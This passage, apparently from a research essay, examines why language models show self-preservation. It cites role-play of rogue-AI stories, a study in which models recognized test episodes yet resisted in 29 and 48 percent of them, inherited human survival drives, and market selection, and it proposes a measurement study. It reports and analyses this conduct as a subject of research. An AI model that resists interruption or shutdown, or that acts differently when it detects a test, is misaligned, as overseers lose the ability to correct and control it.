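Training data is a more likely source. Boudry argues that language models continue the kind of story they find themselves in, so a model in a story about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI. Zhang and colleagues could read the reasoning of three models. Two of them identified nearly every episode as a test and still showed self-preservation in 29 and 48 percent of episodes. This is compatible with playing a part, since a model could recognize a test and still continue the story. An agent with access to real tools could do harm while playing a part.

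People wrote most of the text that models learn from, and natural selection shaped human goals to serve reproduction, as *Instrumental succession* points out. A model may therefore learn a concern with survival that evolved in human ancestors, even without selection among AI systems. Training a model to finish its tasks could add a separate reason to resist interruption, which might explain some of the cases in which agents cited their work.

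Market selection could still spread self-preserving behavior once training has produced it. To test this, researchers would need to measure self-preservation when each model is released, then record how many users and successors the model gains compared with rivals of similar price and ability. They would also need to check whether its successors resemble it. Models with downloadable weights are the best ones to study, because their developers cannot retrain or withdraw copies that other people already have.
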